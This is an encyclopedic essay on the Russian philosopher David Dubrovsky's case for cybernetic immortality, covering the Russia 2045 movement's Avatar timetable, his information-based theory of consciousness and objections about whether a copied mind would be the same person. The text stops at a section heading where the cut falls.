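# David Dubrovsky on cybernetic immortality and moving a personality to a non-biological carrier

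## Dubrovsky and the Russia 2045 movement

David Izrailevich Dubrovsky, born in 1929, is a Russian philosopher who has worked since the early 1960s on the relation between conscious experience and the brain. In his eighties he became the main philosophical defender of Russia 2045, a movement that the internet entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011 to move human personalities onto artificial carriers. English speakers usually know it as the 2045 Initiative. Its final goal was cybernetic immortality, the unlimited continuation of a person's conscious life on something other than a living body. In *Cybernetic Immortality: Fantasy or Scientific Problem?*, Dubrovsky argued that this goal, which many people took for science fiction, was a scientific problem of roughly the same type as spaceflight had been when the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky posed it at the turn of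 the twentieth century.

### A philosopher of mind and brain

Dubrovsky came to philosophy more or less by accident. He told the story at ninety in an interview, Dubrovsky and Reznik's *Philosophy as a Profession and a Way of Life* (2019). He had five years of schooling before the war, served at the front, and applied to the philosophy faculty in Kiev largely because it had fewer applicants per place than the literature faculty. After graduating he taught logic and psychology at a school in Donetsk, then metalwork when the authorities abolished both subjects. In 1957 the city's medical institute hired him to teach philosophy. There he studied neurophysiology and for eleven years ran a seminar on diagnosis for professors of clinical medicine.

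By his own account, Dubrovsky had worked out the main lines of his theory by the early 1960s. He treats an experience as information carried by a brain process, and he uses this idea to explain, among other things, how a thought can move a body. He set out the theory in *Psychic Phenomena and the Brain* (1971), developed it in *Information, Consciousness, Brain* (1980) and presented it most systematically in a 2015 book. He moved to Moscow in 1970 to take a chair at the state university and a post at the journal *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences), and joined the Institute of Philosophy of the Academy of Sciences around 1987.

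The theory drew him into one of the best-known disputes in Soviet philosophy. In 1968 he published an attack on Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist philosopher who held that "the ideal" (thoughts and meanings) belongs to social activity and shared cultural forms, not to the individual brain. Dubrovsky objected that cultural norms have no force until living individuals take them into their consciousness. Ilyenkov replied in the same journal that year. The debate has continued since Ilyenkov's death, and Bolshakov (2026) tries to reconcile the two positions in *The dialectics of the ideal*.

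Dubrovsky turned 95 in 2024. The birthday notice in *Filosofskie nauki*, Marinosyan's *To David Izrailevich Dubrovsky* (2024), describes him as still working as the journal's editor-in-chief, chief research fellow at the Institute of Philosophy, professor at Moscow State University and deputy chair of the Academy's council on the methodology of artificial intelligence and cognitive research. In April 2026 Bolshakov gave birth and death dates for Ilyenkov but only a birth year for Dubrovsky, so Dubrovsky was presumably alive then.

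Dubrovsky uses *subjective reality* to mean conscious experience as it appears to the one who has it, including sensations, thoughts, wishes and the sense of being oneself. It always belongs to a particular self, and it stops in dreamless sleep, a faint or a coma. In his view, animals have it too. A *carrier* is the physical thing or process that embodies information or a mind. The same telephone number can be written in ink on paper or stored as charges in a memory chip, and the ink and the chip are its carriers. The carrier of human experience is brain activity, which Dubrovsky stresses that people never notice. Someone looking at an apple, for example, is aware of the apple but not of any neurons.

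Cybernetic immortality means that a person's subjective reality continues without limit on a non-biological carrier. Very good medicine would not achieve this, because it would keep the biological carrier. A complete archive of the person's memories would not be enough either, because an archive experiences nothing.

### Itskov's movement and its four avatars

Itskov made his money in Russian online media and was about thirty when he started the movement. "Earning and spending money had started to bore me," he told New East Digital Archive, and he wanted to take part in a large social project. His article *Sociocultural aspects of discussions about a cybernetic substratum* lists Russian cosmism among its keywords, linking the project to a current of thought from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries whose followers hoped that science would conquer death and outer space.

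The fullest short description of Itskov's plans comes from a meeting on 3 October 2012. The Academy's Scientific Council on the Methodology of Artificial Intelligence (2012), which Dubrovsky then co-chaired, invited Itskov to speak and circulated a summary by the movement's coordinator, the psychologist Timur Shchukin. According to Shchukin, Itskov had founded Russia 2045 with fifteen scientists, philosophers and public figures. Their plans went well beyond funding research, and Shchukin's list of tasks includes brain modelling, robotics, a schools programme, a business incubator, a set of charitable foundations and a party structure to carry the movement's ideology into politics.

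The movement's central project was Avatar, a four-stage plan. Shchukin described the stages to the council, and The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (2013) gives Itskov's dates for them.

| Stage | Target | What should exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | 2020 | A human-shaped robot that a person controls remotely through a brain–computer interface |
| Avatar B | 2025 | An artificial body whose life-support system keeps a living human brain working |
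| Avatar C | 2035 | A computer model of a person's brain and mind, and a way to transfer the personality to an artificial carrier |
| Avatar D | 2045 | A body of a new kind, for example a hologram or controllable matter, for a mind that no longer depends on a brain |

Avatars A and B keep the person's own brain alive, so they amount to very extensive prosthetics. They would be hard and perhaps impossible to build, but nobody needs a theory of consciousness to say whose mind is inside. The third step, Avatar C, does away with the living brain. Everything contentious in Dubrovsky's case concerns this step, which is why a movement of engineers and entrepreneurs found a philosopher of mind useful.

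Russia 2045 presented the plan at the Global Future 2045 congress, held in Moscow from 17 to 20 February 2012. A centre at the Academy's Institute of Oriental Studies co-organised it. Tuchina (2012), in *International Congress "Global Future 2045"*, reports about 1,500 participants and more than fifty speakers, though Dubrovsky later put the attendance at about 1,000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most famous guest. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom said that, in the long run, copying the brain digitally was more likely than biology to lead to extremely long life. A yoga master and an Orthodox archbishop also spoke, and Tuchina thinks this exchange between science and religion set the congress apart from similar ones.

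Tuchina also says the main obstacle was that researchers did not understand well enough how the brain works. Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky, who led the movement's own brain project, nevertheless set a schedule. He allotted 2013 to analysing the experimental data and 2014 to working out how the brain operates. He hoped for an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015 and thought a full-scale working model would probably follow no later than 2021.

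The second congress took place at Lincoln Center in New York in June 2013. The speakers included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, the physicist Roger Penrose and the geneticist George Church. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro brought an android double of himself that he used to meet students at a distant institute. He controlled it over the internet, not with his brain. The Moscow Times concluded from the neuroscientists' remarks that the timetable was "ambitious to the point of being unrealistic". Archbishop Lazar Puhalo said that a lot of the project could not be done.

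By then Itskov had spent about $3 million promoting his vision, a small sum for such a task, and he was looking for investors. *How would you like to invest in immortality* (Dillow, 2013) describes a company that Itskov planned to announce that June. Investors would fund research into neuroscience and consciousness, and the early ones would get the technology first. Itskov expected it to mature in the 2040s.

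The movement's size is hard to determine. In 2012, both Dubrovsky and *Filosofskie nauki* reported that it had more than 15,000 supporters, and a year later Dubrovsky reported more than 25,000. Neither figure comes with a definition of "supporter", so both may include people who only expressed interest as well as those who contributed work or money.

### Dubrovsky's part in it

Dubrovsky was active in the Russia 2045 movement. He spoke at the Moscow congress on consciousness, the brain and the prospects for transforming human nature, and wrote essays on the movement's behalf. He also edited *Global Future 2045: Convergent Technologies and Transhumanist Evolution*, a 272-page volume that the movement's scientific council published in 2013. In his article *Human Nature, Mass Consciousness and the Global Future* (2013), he writes of "we, the active representatives" of Russia 2045 and describes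 the council as the body that works out how to reach the movement's goals.

Dubrovsky's influence shows in the movement's statements. When Shchukin explained to the AI council why a mind could in principle run on a non-biological carrier, he relied on two principles, one about functions and one about information, and worded them almost exactly as Dubrovsky does in his essay on immortality. The movement probably borrowed from Dubrovsky rather than the reverse, since his 1980 book, published the year Itskov was born, had already discussed the principle about information at length.

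That essay is the central text for his position, but its Russian version is undated. In a companion piece, *Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis. What Next?*, Dubrovsky calls the Moscow congress recent and promises to discuss in his next article whether the movement's aims are achievable. The immortality essay takes up that question, so it very likely came after February 2012. By 3 October, the AI council had listed it among the background material for Itskov's visit. The English version came later. *Considering Cybernetic Immortality*, a Fight Aging! blog post that excerpts it, links to its publication in the transhumanist *h+ Magazine* on 21 January 2013.

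Dubrovsky took the phrase "cybernetic immortality" from the "Cybernetic Manifesto" by Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born computer scientist who had emigrated to the United States, and Cliff Joslyn, an American systems scientist. He quotes their claim that the human will to immortality is a natural continuation of the will to live. They argue that religions owed much of their strength to the promise of an afterlife, but that critical scientific thinking has made this promise less and less believable. The successes of science, they write, now allow people to "raise the banner of cybernetic immortality". Dubrovsky adds that Russia 2045 is the movement now raising that banner.

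The AI council later listed the manifesto alongside Dubrovsky's two essays for the October meeting, and he reprinted it in the 2013 volume, judging by a citation in *Transhumanism on a possibility of real immortality*. But he takes only an aspiration and a name from the passages he quotes. His argument that cybernetic immortality is possible rests on his own account of information and the brain, and he considers it desirable because he thinks consumer civilisation is approaching breakdown.

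### What became of the movement

The movement missed its first two deadlines. Parts of Avatar A existed before the timetable began. In 2012 Dubrovsky could already point to paralysed patients who moved a computer cursor or a wheelchair by thought, through a chip in the brain. But Shchukin had promised the Moscow congress a robot that looks exactly like a human being, can do more than a human body can, and obeys its operator's brain directly. No such machine was available in 2020. Avatar B required keeping a human brain alive and in communication with the world inside an artificial body, which nobody had done by the end of 2025. Dunin-Barkovsky's date for a full working model of the brain had also passed by then. The deadlines for Avatars C and D are still ahead, but C was supposed to build on that model.

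Missed dates count against the confidence with which Dubrovsky and Itskov spoke of schedules, but they do not refute the idea, because Dubrovsky's argument is about what is possible in principle. In the essay, he saw grounds to hope for a breakthrough in understanding how the brain produces subjective reality within ten to fifteen years, or between 2022 and 2027.

The organisation seems to have faded. Itskov announced at the close of the Moscow congress that the event would become annual, but the New York meeting appears to have been the last. He was still explaining the plan in a 2016 BBC *Horizon* documentary, where he described the ultimate goal as transferring a personality into a new artificial carrier. There is little sign of organised activity after that.

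Dubrovsky had also moved on from the movement. In the 2019 interview he says he has told almost all of his scientific biography, but he mentions neither Itskov nor Russia 2045. He still calls for a new philosophy that would prepare people for a technological transformation of human nature, though he concedes to Reznik that what he says about it is very weakly grounded and borders on fantasy. This position is very different from the opening lines of the 2012 essay.

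Russian philosophers still discuss the idea without the movement. *Review of the panel discussion "Philosophical and Ethical Analysis"* (Gurov, Alekseeva and Konkova, 2024) covers a March 2024 session in Samara about death and human existence "in the context of cybernetic immortality".

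## Why he thought a mind could run on a non-biological carrier

A person can be moved out of a living brain only if something other than a living brain can have experiences. Dubrovsky addresses this in one short paragraph of his immortality essay and gives his full reasoning in *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness". Theoretical solution of its main questions* (2019), an article in *AIMS Neuroscience*. The "hard problem" is what philosophers call the difficulty of explaining what connects experience with brain processes.

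### From information to experience

A brain process has mass, energy and a position in space. A wish or a pain, according to Dubrovsky, has none of these, and yet people move their arms because they want to. He looked for a concept that applies to both sides and chose information, in the ordinary sense of the content of a message or signal. His theory starts from three premises:

1. Information exists only in a physical carrier, never apart from one.
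2. Information is invariant with respect to the physical properties of its carrier. For a given self-organizing system (an organism, a person or a community), physically different carriers can embody and convey the same information.
3. An experience, such as the sight of an object, can count as information about that object.

His example of invariance is a forecast of rain. One person can pass it to another in speech, writing or Morse code. Sound waves, ink and electrical pulses differ in mass, energy and timing, but the recipient learns the same thing from each.

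Dubrovsky says that no observation has refuted the two principles about information. He claims less for the premise about experience, which he calls an "intuitively acceptable agreement", though he thinks everyday life and science convincingly confirm it. Readers can reject this premise, and much of his argument depends on it. Seeing an apple gives someone information about it, but philosophers disagree about whether that information accounts for the whole experience, including how the red looks. Petr Abramov, who reviewed Dubrovsky's 2015 book in 2017, calls the theory non-reductionist because, on his reading, it treats information as only one aspect of consciousness. This poses a difficulty for the case for transfer, because if experience has other aspects, a machine could reproduce the information without them.

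Dubrovsky next asks how an experience, A, relates to the brain process that carries it, X. He answers that the two happen at the same time, have the same cause and correspond one to one, so that X is the code in which A exists. He calls this link *code dependence*. X does not cause A the way a spark causes a fire. Similarly, ink on a page embodies a sentence and does not produce it as a later effect.

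One-to-one correspondence seems to conflict with invariance, because it gives each experience exactly one carrier. Dubrovsky answers that evolution or learning set up the link between A and X. The link could have turned out differently, but once it exists, the organism relies on it. He compares it to the genetic code, which Francis Crick thought could have had almost any structure and was probably an accident. So in a given brain at a given moment, A has one carrier, although something physically different could have carried it.

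He explains how thoughts move bodies in the same way. When a teacher says "Come up to me!" and a student comes, the meaning of the words determines what happens, since different words or signals with the same meaning would have had the same effect. The physical properties of the sound play a part but do not explain the result by themselves. If a thought also works like this, its effects depend on the information and the established code, and other materials might be able to carry it.

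A younger critic, Anastasia Zhudina, has argued that the theory amounts to the view that mental events are just physical events. This matters for transfer, because if pain is just a certain process in neurons, nothing without neurons can be in pain. Dubrovsky replies in *On the Concepts of Mental Causation and Informational Causation* (2025) that an experience always exists in a brain process but is not identical to it, because nobody can ascribe mass or spatial properties to an experience. But as Abramov had already pointed out against this kind of argument, a photon has no mass and is still physical. Dubrovsky's case is stronger when he appeals to functionalists such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who define a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of.

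### From teeth to minds

Dubrovsky's other main principle is the isofunctionalism of systems, which he credits to Alan Turing. It means that physically different materials can reproduce the same function or set of functions. His "model example", given in a footnote, is a dentist who replaces a natural tooth with an artificial one, which keeps the function but changes the material. He finds it hard to set any limit to this kind of substitution, since surgeons already replace many organs and have begun to put chips in the brain.

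He concludes that subjective reality is "a functional property of the neurodynamic self-organizing system", by which he means the brain's organized activity, and that there is "no theoretical prohibition" on realizing that property in other suitable materials.

The conclusion also requires experience to be a functional property, which is not one of the three premises. The tooth is a good example of isofunctionalism because a tooth only has to bite and chew, and anyone can check whether the new one does. Nobody can check for experience this way. The brain chips that Dubrovsky mentions do not support the claim either. A chip that lets a paralysed patient steer a wheelchair replaces a connection between the brain and the outside world, but the part of the brain that has the experience still consists of living neurons.

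### What engineers would have to reproduce

Dubrovsky did not think copying a brain's contents would be enough. In 1998 Alexander Bolonkin, another advocate of electronic immortality, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that people would soon be able to rewrite all the information in their neurons onto a chip, and he promised immortality by 2020. Dubrovsky objected that nobody knows how to do this, or even what "all the information" in a brain would include. He said a chip that did hold it would be only an archive, like a very detailed book about the person. He thought the hardest part of the problem was reproducing the *self-organization* that gives rise to subjective reality.

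He locates this self-organization in what he calls the Ego-system, a subsystem of the brain responsible for a person's individual traits. He relies on the work of neuroscientists such as Antonio Damasio, Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi to argue that it exists. The Ego-system has a genetic level, which holds inherited dispositions, and a biographical level, which holds what the person has acquired during life. It works partly consciously and partly unconsciously.

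Dubrovsky thinks information becomes experience in the Ego-system in two stages. Most of the brain's processing goes on "in the dark", without being experienced, a phrase he takes from the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. In the first stage, information reaches the Ego-system but stays in the dark. In the second, the Ego-system recodes it into a form it can use directly, which produces "information about information". Someone who sees a tree, for example, has information about the tree and also knows that he is seeing it. He isn't aware of the neurons that carry this information, so Dubrovsky says he has it in "pure form". To explain the mechanism, Dubrovsky cites the Russian physiologist A. M. Ivanitsky, who thought that a sensation arises when signals return from the brain's memory and motivation centres to the area that first received the stimulus, where the brain combines what the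 stimulus is with what it means to the organism.

Dubrovsky also argues that the Ego-system organizes itself. Suppose someone picturing A decides to picture B instead. Brain process X carries A and another, Y, carries B, so the change from A to B is also a change from X to Y. People who direct their thoughts therefore direct some of their own brain processes, without noticing it. But the self that directs them is the Ego-system, which also consists of brain processes, so the Ego-system controls itself. Dubrovsky explains free will as this kind of determination from within.

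The argument assumes, as most people do, that we direct our own thoughts. Someone who believes that X leads to Y by itself, with a feeling of control merely accompanying it, will reject this premise. Self-control is also not enough for experience, since a computer's operating system manages its own memory and few people would say that it feels anything. Dubrovsky needs the two-stage coding to distinguish systems that have experience from those that only control themselves, but this is the least detailed part of his theory.

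Anyone who wanted to build a substitute would also have to find the code. Dubrovsky distinguishes a direct task, in which researchers have a code and look for the information in it, from a reverse task, in which they have the information and look for its carrier. Most work on the brain is of the reverse kind. He admits that invariance, the principle that allows for a non-biological mind, makes this work harder, because the same information could have various carriers.

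He was encouraged by experiments in which researchers used brain scans to reconstruct pictures, and even film fragments, that people were viewing. But he called this only a first step, since a scan reflects the underlying code very indirectly. The reconstructions also leave out most of what an adequate model would have to include. Such a model would need memory and the distinction between self and not-self that he finds in every experience. It would also have to capture an experience's timing, content and category, whether the person accepts it as true, how much it matters to them and what it moves them to do.

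### Replacing the reader

Dubrovsky states the principle of invariance "for a given self-organizing system". This qualification is important for cybernetic immortality. The rain forecast survives the change from speech to Morse code only if the recipient knows Morse code. The example therefore shows that a message can change its carrier while its reader stays the same, but Avatar C, the step in Itskov's plan that does away with the living brain, also does away with the reader.

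Dubrovsky's distinction between "natural" and "alien" codes can describe this difficulty. A system can use a natural code directly, but must first translate an alien one. The code in a person's brain is natural for that person's Ego-system, but it would be alien to a machine unless engineers built the machine to use it or translated it into the machine's own code. Dubrovsky remarks in passing that any translation loses some of the original content, and says that this needs special analysis. He does not provide that analysis or apply the remark to the transfer of minds.

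His wording provides a partial answer. He allows the "given system" to be a community, whose members have different brains. Two people can understand the same forecast, so invariance holds across some changes of reader. But these readers are all living human beings who have learned the same language, so their understanding is little evidence that a reader made of something else could understand it too. To reach that conclusion, Dubrovsky has to rely on isofunctionalism and claim that the reader is itself a set of functions that other materials can reproduce. Invariance therefore supports his conclusion much less than its place among the premises suggests.

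### Searle's objection

That leaves the question of whether a system with the right functions would have any experience. John Searle, an American philosopher whose book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* Dubrovsky cites, argued that a computer program could not be enough. In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. A computer also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program does not produce understanding. In a 2010 article, S. Yu. Nechaev thinks the Chinese Room refutes any possibility of "strong" artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that really has a mind.

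Searle called his own view "biological naturalism", as Alexander Razin notes in *Morality and the Brain* (2017). He held that consciousness is a feature of the brain roughly as being liquid is a feature of a mass of water molecules, a comparison S. Yu. Goncharova discusses in a critical article on his solution. On this view, a computer model of a brain is no more conscious than a computer model of water is wet. But Searle allowed that a material other than neurons might produce consciousness if it had the same causal powers as the brain.

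Searle and Dubrovsky agree that a non-biological mind is possible in principle, but Dubrovsky thinks reproducing the brain's functional organization is enough, while Searle held that the carrier must have the physical powers that produce consciousness. The difference was important for Russia 2045 because Avatar C called for a *computer model* of a person's brain and mind. Searle's argument applies directly to such a model, but it would not rule out an artificial brain built from some new material.

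Dubrovsky published a separate critique of Searle in the journal *Voprosy filosofii*, but his own theory also supplies part of a reply. It holds that information is more than a string of symbols and has a meaning and a use for the system that has it. The man in Searle's Chinese room handles symbols that mean nothing to him, so he lacks information in Dubrovsky's sense. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Searle, since it leaves open how symbols would come to mean something to a machine.

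He also maintains that a description of functions is logically independent of a description of physical properties. This is true, but a function may still require particular materials. An engineer can specify what a heart valve must do without mentioning any material, yet most materials would make a useless valve. Experience may also depend on what a system is made of. Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, for instance, trace it to quantum processes inside neurons. Dubrovsky answers in his *Critical Analysis of the Penrose–Hameroff Theory of Consciousness* that their theory has received no confirmation in twenty years. That is a fair reply to them, but experience could still depend on the physical system in some other way. Tononi, whose earlier work Dubrovsky uses to support the Ego-system, has since developed a theory that ties consciousness to a system's physical causal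 structure rather than its functions. If Tononi is right, two systems could do all the same things and only one of them be conscious.

Dubrovsky tries to explain why some of the brain's information processing is accompanied by experience. He argues that animals that move around need fast central control over a vast number of cells, each with its own long-established programs. Experience gives the animal a simple summary of its situation that it can act on at once. Plants, which stay in one place, never developed it. This may well explain why experience is useful, but it does not show that every system with equally fast control must feel something. Chalmers tried to close this gap with an argument about replacing neurons one at a time, but Dubrovsky leaves the question of mechanism to neuroscience.

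### Conceivable and feasible

In the 2019 article Dubrovsky infers only that a non-biological mind is theoretically *conceivable*. Three sentences later he writes that it "is possible to create" the necessary elements and build a self-organizing system out of them. This second claim is much stronger, and he gives no separate argument for it. Even if no known law forbids such a mind, people may be unable to build one. His favourite comparison is with spaceflight, but Tsiolkovsky had an equation relating a rocket's speed to its exhaust velocity and the amount of fuel it burned, while Dubrovsky had no equivalent that an engineer could use to design such a system.

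Dubrovsky suggests in the immortality essay that a non-biological structure could be simpler than a brain, because living things achieve reliability through enormous redundancy. Fish produce millions of eggs, few of which survive, and a person can lose millions of neurons in a stroke without much lasting effect. A machine could be reliable by other means. He also thought that researchers might not have to wait for neuroscience, since they could analyse conscious thought itself and build models of it. He expected that the first artificial bodies would probably combine biological and non-biological parts.

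The argument from redundancy is risky, though, because nobody knows which features of the brain produce experience and which are spare. An engineer who simplified the design might remove a feature that experience depends on, and the machine's behaviour might not reveal the loss.

Dubrovsky became more cautious about the state of the technology. In *The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence and the problem of consciousness* (2021), he wrote of the "huge distance" between the artificial intelligence of the time and natural intelligence. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have since closed much of that distance in solving problems. Their complex reasoning has not made the case for machine experience any clearer, because it gives no convincing ground for calling them conscious. In his reply to Zhudina, Dubrovsky acknowledged that his theory was incomplete and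 that a better one might replace it.

### Two experiments for language models

Andreas Marinosyan, a doctoral student at Moscow City University, has made the most concrete attempt to apply the theory. In a 2025 article on possible uses of Dubrovsky's theory in AI design, he treats the theory as a kind of design specification and proposes two systems based on it.

The first is a language model with a "self-context", a running internal record that no user supplies. Sensors add information about the system's real or simulated body to this record, and the model adds its own goals, conclusions and comments on earlier entries. It runs continuously, even when nobody is talking to it. Training rewards the model for keeping the record coherent and reaching the goals it has set there. The model predicts whether it will succeed at a task before attempting it, and learns from its mistakes. The self-context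 stands in for information in "pure form", and the model's comments on it stand in for information about information.

Marinosyan wants to find out whether this arrangement changes how the system behaves. A sentence such as "I am aware that I am thinking" would prove nothing, because the model could have learned it from its training texts, so he would look for systematic differences between the data the model receives and what it records. For example, it might persistently leave out a real threat or organize its behaviour around an object that does not exist. He regards such "phantom" representations as possible first signs of something mental. But language models already produce false information, so researchers would need a way to tell a phantom from an ordinary error.

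The second design separates thought from language. The system does most of its work in continuous numerical representations and turns them into words only when simpler processes fail. Marinosyan compares this to a driver who steers without thinking until another car swerves, then starts talking himself through the situation. The experiment would test how the separation affects the system's abilities and whether it encourages features associated with subjective reality. He doubts the design would be enough to produce subjective reality itself.

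Both designs are proposals, and the article reports no results from either. Marinosyan does not claim to solve the hard problem, because even a machine that performed every function a theory requires would provide no direct evidence of experience. He aims to link particular changes in a system's design to changes in its behaviour. If nothing new appeared, he writes, the conditions might be insufficient or the theory might need refining. A firmer test is his expectation that such a system will develop counterparts of human psychological quirks and even disorders without anyone programming them in. If it does not, he says, his premises will need revision.

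## Whether the same person would survive the transfer

Even if a machine could have experiences, anyone considering a transfer would want to know whether those experiences would be their own. Dubrovsky came close to this question when he criticized Alexander Bolonkin's plan to copy brains onto chips. Bolonkin imagined an "electronic man" who could take on any body, would need no air, water or food, and could cross space at the speed of light. Dubrovsky did not doubt that computers would become powerful enough, since IBM had announced a machine to match the brain by 2019. But he argued that the recording would only be like a book about the person, which people could print in any number and beam into space, but which would contain no thinking, self-aware being.

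This is a good answer to Bolonkin, but it doesn't cover the case where engineers add the self-organization that produces experience, which the chip lacks. The result would be conscious, and it might or might not be the person whose brain they had recorded. The comparison with a book makes the problem worse, because an engineer who could build one conscious machine from the record could build ten.

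### What keeps a self the same

Dubrovsky holds that every experience belongs to a particular "I" with its own identity and history. In his 2019 article on the hard problem, he writes of the self's "relative identity to itself", presumably because a self changes all the time but remains the same self.

In his article *Subjective Reality* (2018), Dubrovsky writes that the self stays whole because internal "registers" limit how far any local change can go. Their failure can cause a severe disorder such as a split personality. The self also has content only in relation to what it is not. Dubrovsky lists seven such relations: to outside objects, to one's own body, to oneself, to another person, to "we", to "they", and to something absolute such as God or nature. He thinks none of them makes full sense without the others.

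Deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma interrupt experience, yet the same person wakes up. In Dubrovsky's theory, the obvious candidate for what preserves the person through the interruption is the Ego-system, which works partly unconsciously and which he credits with maintaining identity. But the sleeper's brain also persists through the night, so sleep can't show whether the person depends on that particular brain and its continuing activity, or only on a pattern of organization that something else could also have. The choice between these two views makes no difference for anyone who has lived so far, but it affects whether a person would survive Avatar C, the stage of Itskov's plan that replaces the living brain with a computer model.

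Dubrovsky's account of the transition does not settle the matter either. He called the combination of biological and non-biological parts in one system a transitional stage on the way to cybernetic immortality, and in 2013 he described a step-by-step conversion of the biological body into non-biological forms. In *The Global Future and the Russia 2045 Movement* (2013), Itskov similarly looks forward to neuroprostheses that replace damaged areas of the brain and to extra memory built into the body. On this route nobody makes a copy, and the person changes gradually, as people do anyway.

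But in his 2013 article, Dubrovsky also recommends the non-biological path because it relies on digital modelling and emulation of the brain, and in his immortality essay he counts supercomputer models of the mind among the intermediate steps. An emulation is a second object that engineers build alongside the brain it imitates. Dubrovsky treats conversion and emulation as parts of one programme, although they would have very different consequences for the person.

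### When the original is still alive

Two things, such as two new coins, can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Philosophers call being exactly alike qualitative identity, and being the same thing numerical identity. Russian has everyday phrases for the two, *takoi zhe* ("just like it") and *tot zhe* ("the very same one"). The Polish writer Stanisław Lem asked whether a copied human being would be the same person as the original or another person just like them.

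The psychologist Alexander Poddyakov retells Lem's example in *Can We Copy the Mind?* (2013), an article against transhumanism that does not name Dubrovsky. A man wants to travel to another planet. A machine scans him atom by atom and sends the data ahead, a printer there rebuilds him, and a device destroys the original. One day the device that destroys the original breaks down, and the man walks out of the booth and asks whether the trip has failed. The operator says it has not and shows him a monitor on which the traveller is already greeting his colleagues. The device is working again, so the operator asks the man to go back into the booth to be destroyed as a surplus copy. Poddyakov then asks how many parents would send a child this way, and which of them would explain to the child why it had to go back into the booth.

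Avatar C raises the same problem. Suppose technicians scan Anna's brain without harming it and start a machine that has her memories, her character and, we assume, real experiences. Anna and the machine both remember the scan, and both sincerely say "I am Anna". If someone now pricks Anna's finger, she feels it and the machine doesn't. They are therefore two subjects, and they cannot both be the one person who lay down in the scanner. Anna has the better claim to be that person, since she was only scanned.

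Now suppose the scan kills Anna. The machine has exactly the same parts, memories and experiences as in the first case, so it is hard to see how her death could turn it from a copy into Anna herself.

Danila Medvedev, a leading Russian transhumanist whom Poddyakov quotes, calls such questions "rubbish". He expects people to split themselves happily to get a job done and then destroy the copies they no longer need, so that the number of each person will be a changing fraction rather than one or several. This view is at least consistent, but it gives up the idea of a particular "I" with its own history, which Dubrovsky's theory depends on.

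A more careful defence comes from the English philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is connected to you by memory, character and intention, not that they are the same person as you. If Anna were dying, she might well care a great deal about a successor who remembered her life and finished her work. But the movement went further and promised her that her own conscious life would go on.

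Poddyakov also doubts that anyone could keep a mind in storage. He suspects that a mind has to keep working at least faintly to exist, and even a sleeping mind changes. A stored copy would therefore drift away from the original, and people would have to keep making new ones. They would also have to decide whether to erase the old copies, overwrite them or leave them asleep for ever, though by then the copies would have become individuals. Dubrovsky could avoid this difficulty by saying that nobody exists in a stored record until it runs. But Poddyakov is right that the copy's life diverges from the original's once it does run.

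In the immortality essay and the 2013 article, Dubrovsky does not discuss the case where the original is still alive, and his descriptions of the self in 2018 and 2019 are compatible with either answer. He comes closest to settling it near the end of the essay, where he lists the "re-embodiment of the personality" among the difficult problems that humanity will face after it has solved the technical ones. But Anna needs the answer before she is scanned.

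### Vasilyev's argument against copying

Vadim Vasilyev, a philosopher at Moscow State University, argues in *Human Mind and Its Carriers* (2021) that copying can never transfer a person. This is an objection to the idea of transfer rather than a reply to Dubrovsky's essay, since Vasilyev does not name him.

Vasilyev starts with ordinary objects. The kettle in the kitchen is the one that was there yesterday, provided nobody has swapped it for a perfect replica. If there was no swap, yesterday's kettle and today's were in the same place at every moment in between. So even a short gap in existence destroys identity. If a kettle vanished for a few moments and an indistinguishable one appeared on the same spot, it would be a different kettle, because there was no kettle anywhere during the gap.

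It is less clear what has to continue for a person to remain the same, since consciousness comes and goes. Memory alone is not enough, because a man may remember a party he never went to, and his false memory may happen to match what a real guest saw. According to Vasilyev, he was there only if the perceptions he remembers belong to a single stream of perceptions that has continued unbroken to the present. People form the idea of an "I" that stays the same by reflecting on their memories of this stream, and the idea is true because the stream is unbroken.

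Vasilyev argues that a person's stream of perceptions needs something like a place in which to occur. If only time and cause linked one perception to the next, two later streams could continue the same earlier one, and one person could become two. He sees no good reason to believe in a soul that could be this place, so he concludes that it must be physical. The brain produces the stream and makes it this person's rather than someone else's. Because the brain is a physical object, the rule for kettles applies to it. The person is gone if the brain is destroyed, and copying its organization onto another device only creates a duplicate, while the original person stays where they were.

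People can easily imagine waking up in another body, which seems to count against this. Vasilyev answers that they can also imagine flying without any equipment, and that both are logically possible but ruled out by the laws of nature. He adds that people could not move to a new body even if the old one survived, as Anna's does in the first case. If they could, their existence in the new body would depend on whether the old one was preserved, even though the old one could no longer sustain them.

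Vasilyev's argument is weakest where it relies on an unbroken stream of experience. He accepts that consciousness can disappear in deep sleep, so he needs perceptions that continue while nobody is conscious of them. If Dubrovsky is right that experience stops, nobody who has slept soundly has an unbroken stream of it. Vasilyev could appeal instead to the brain, which does last through the night. But identity would then depend on the brain alone, and he would need another reason why the rule for kettles should apply to people. He himself cites John Locke's view that different kinds of things have different conditions for remaining the same.

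### What Dubrovsky could reply

Dubrovsky could say that a person is more like information than a physical object. The same information can exist in different carriers, so a novel survives the loss of its manuscript if someone has copied it. If people are like novels in this way, a person would also survive the loss of their body if they had been copied.

I don't think he can give this reply, however. Two printed copies of a novel are the same novel, but the pinprick shows that Anna and her machine are different subjects. On his own theory, an experience at any given moment corresponds one to one with the process that carries it, and it belongs to a particular self. Two carriers running side by side would therefore have two sets of experiences and two selves, however similar. His principle of invariance, that information can change carriers, allows for a person exactly like Anna, but it doesn't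 show that Anna herself would survive.

Dubrovsky would do better to accept that something must continue and to disagree about what it is. The brain's molecules are constantly replaced while its activity goes on. On his 2018 account, a self actively maintains its own identity, so he could say that the person lasts as long as this self-maintenance continues, whatever material it runs in. That would also explain why people survive dreamless sleep, provided the process continues unconsciously. But he would have to give up copying and rely only on the gradual route, because a computer model built from a scan would start a new process, and Avatar C in that form would produce a duplicate.

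### Replacing the brain piece by piece

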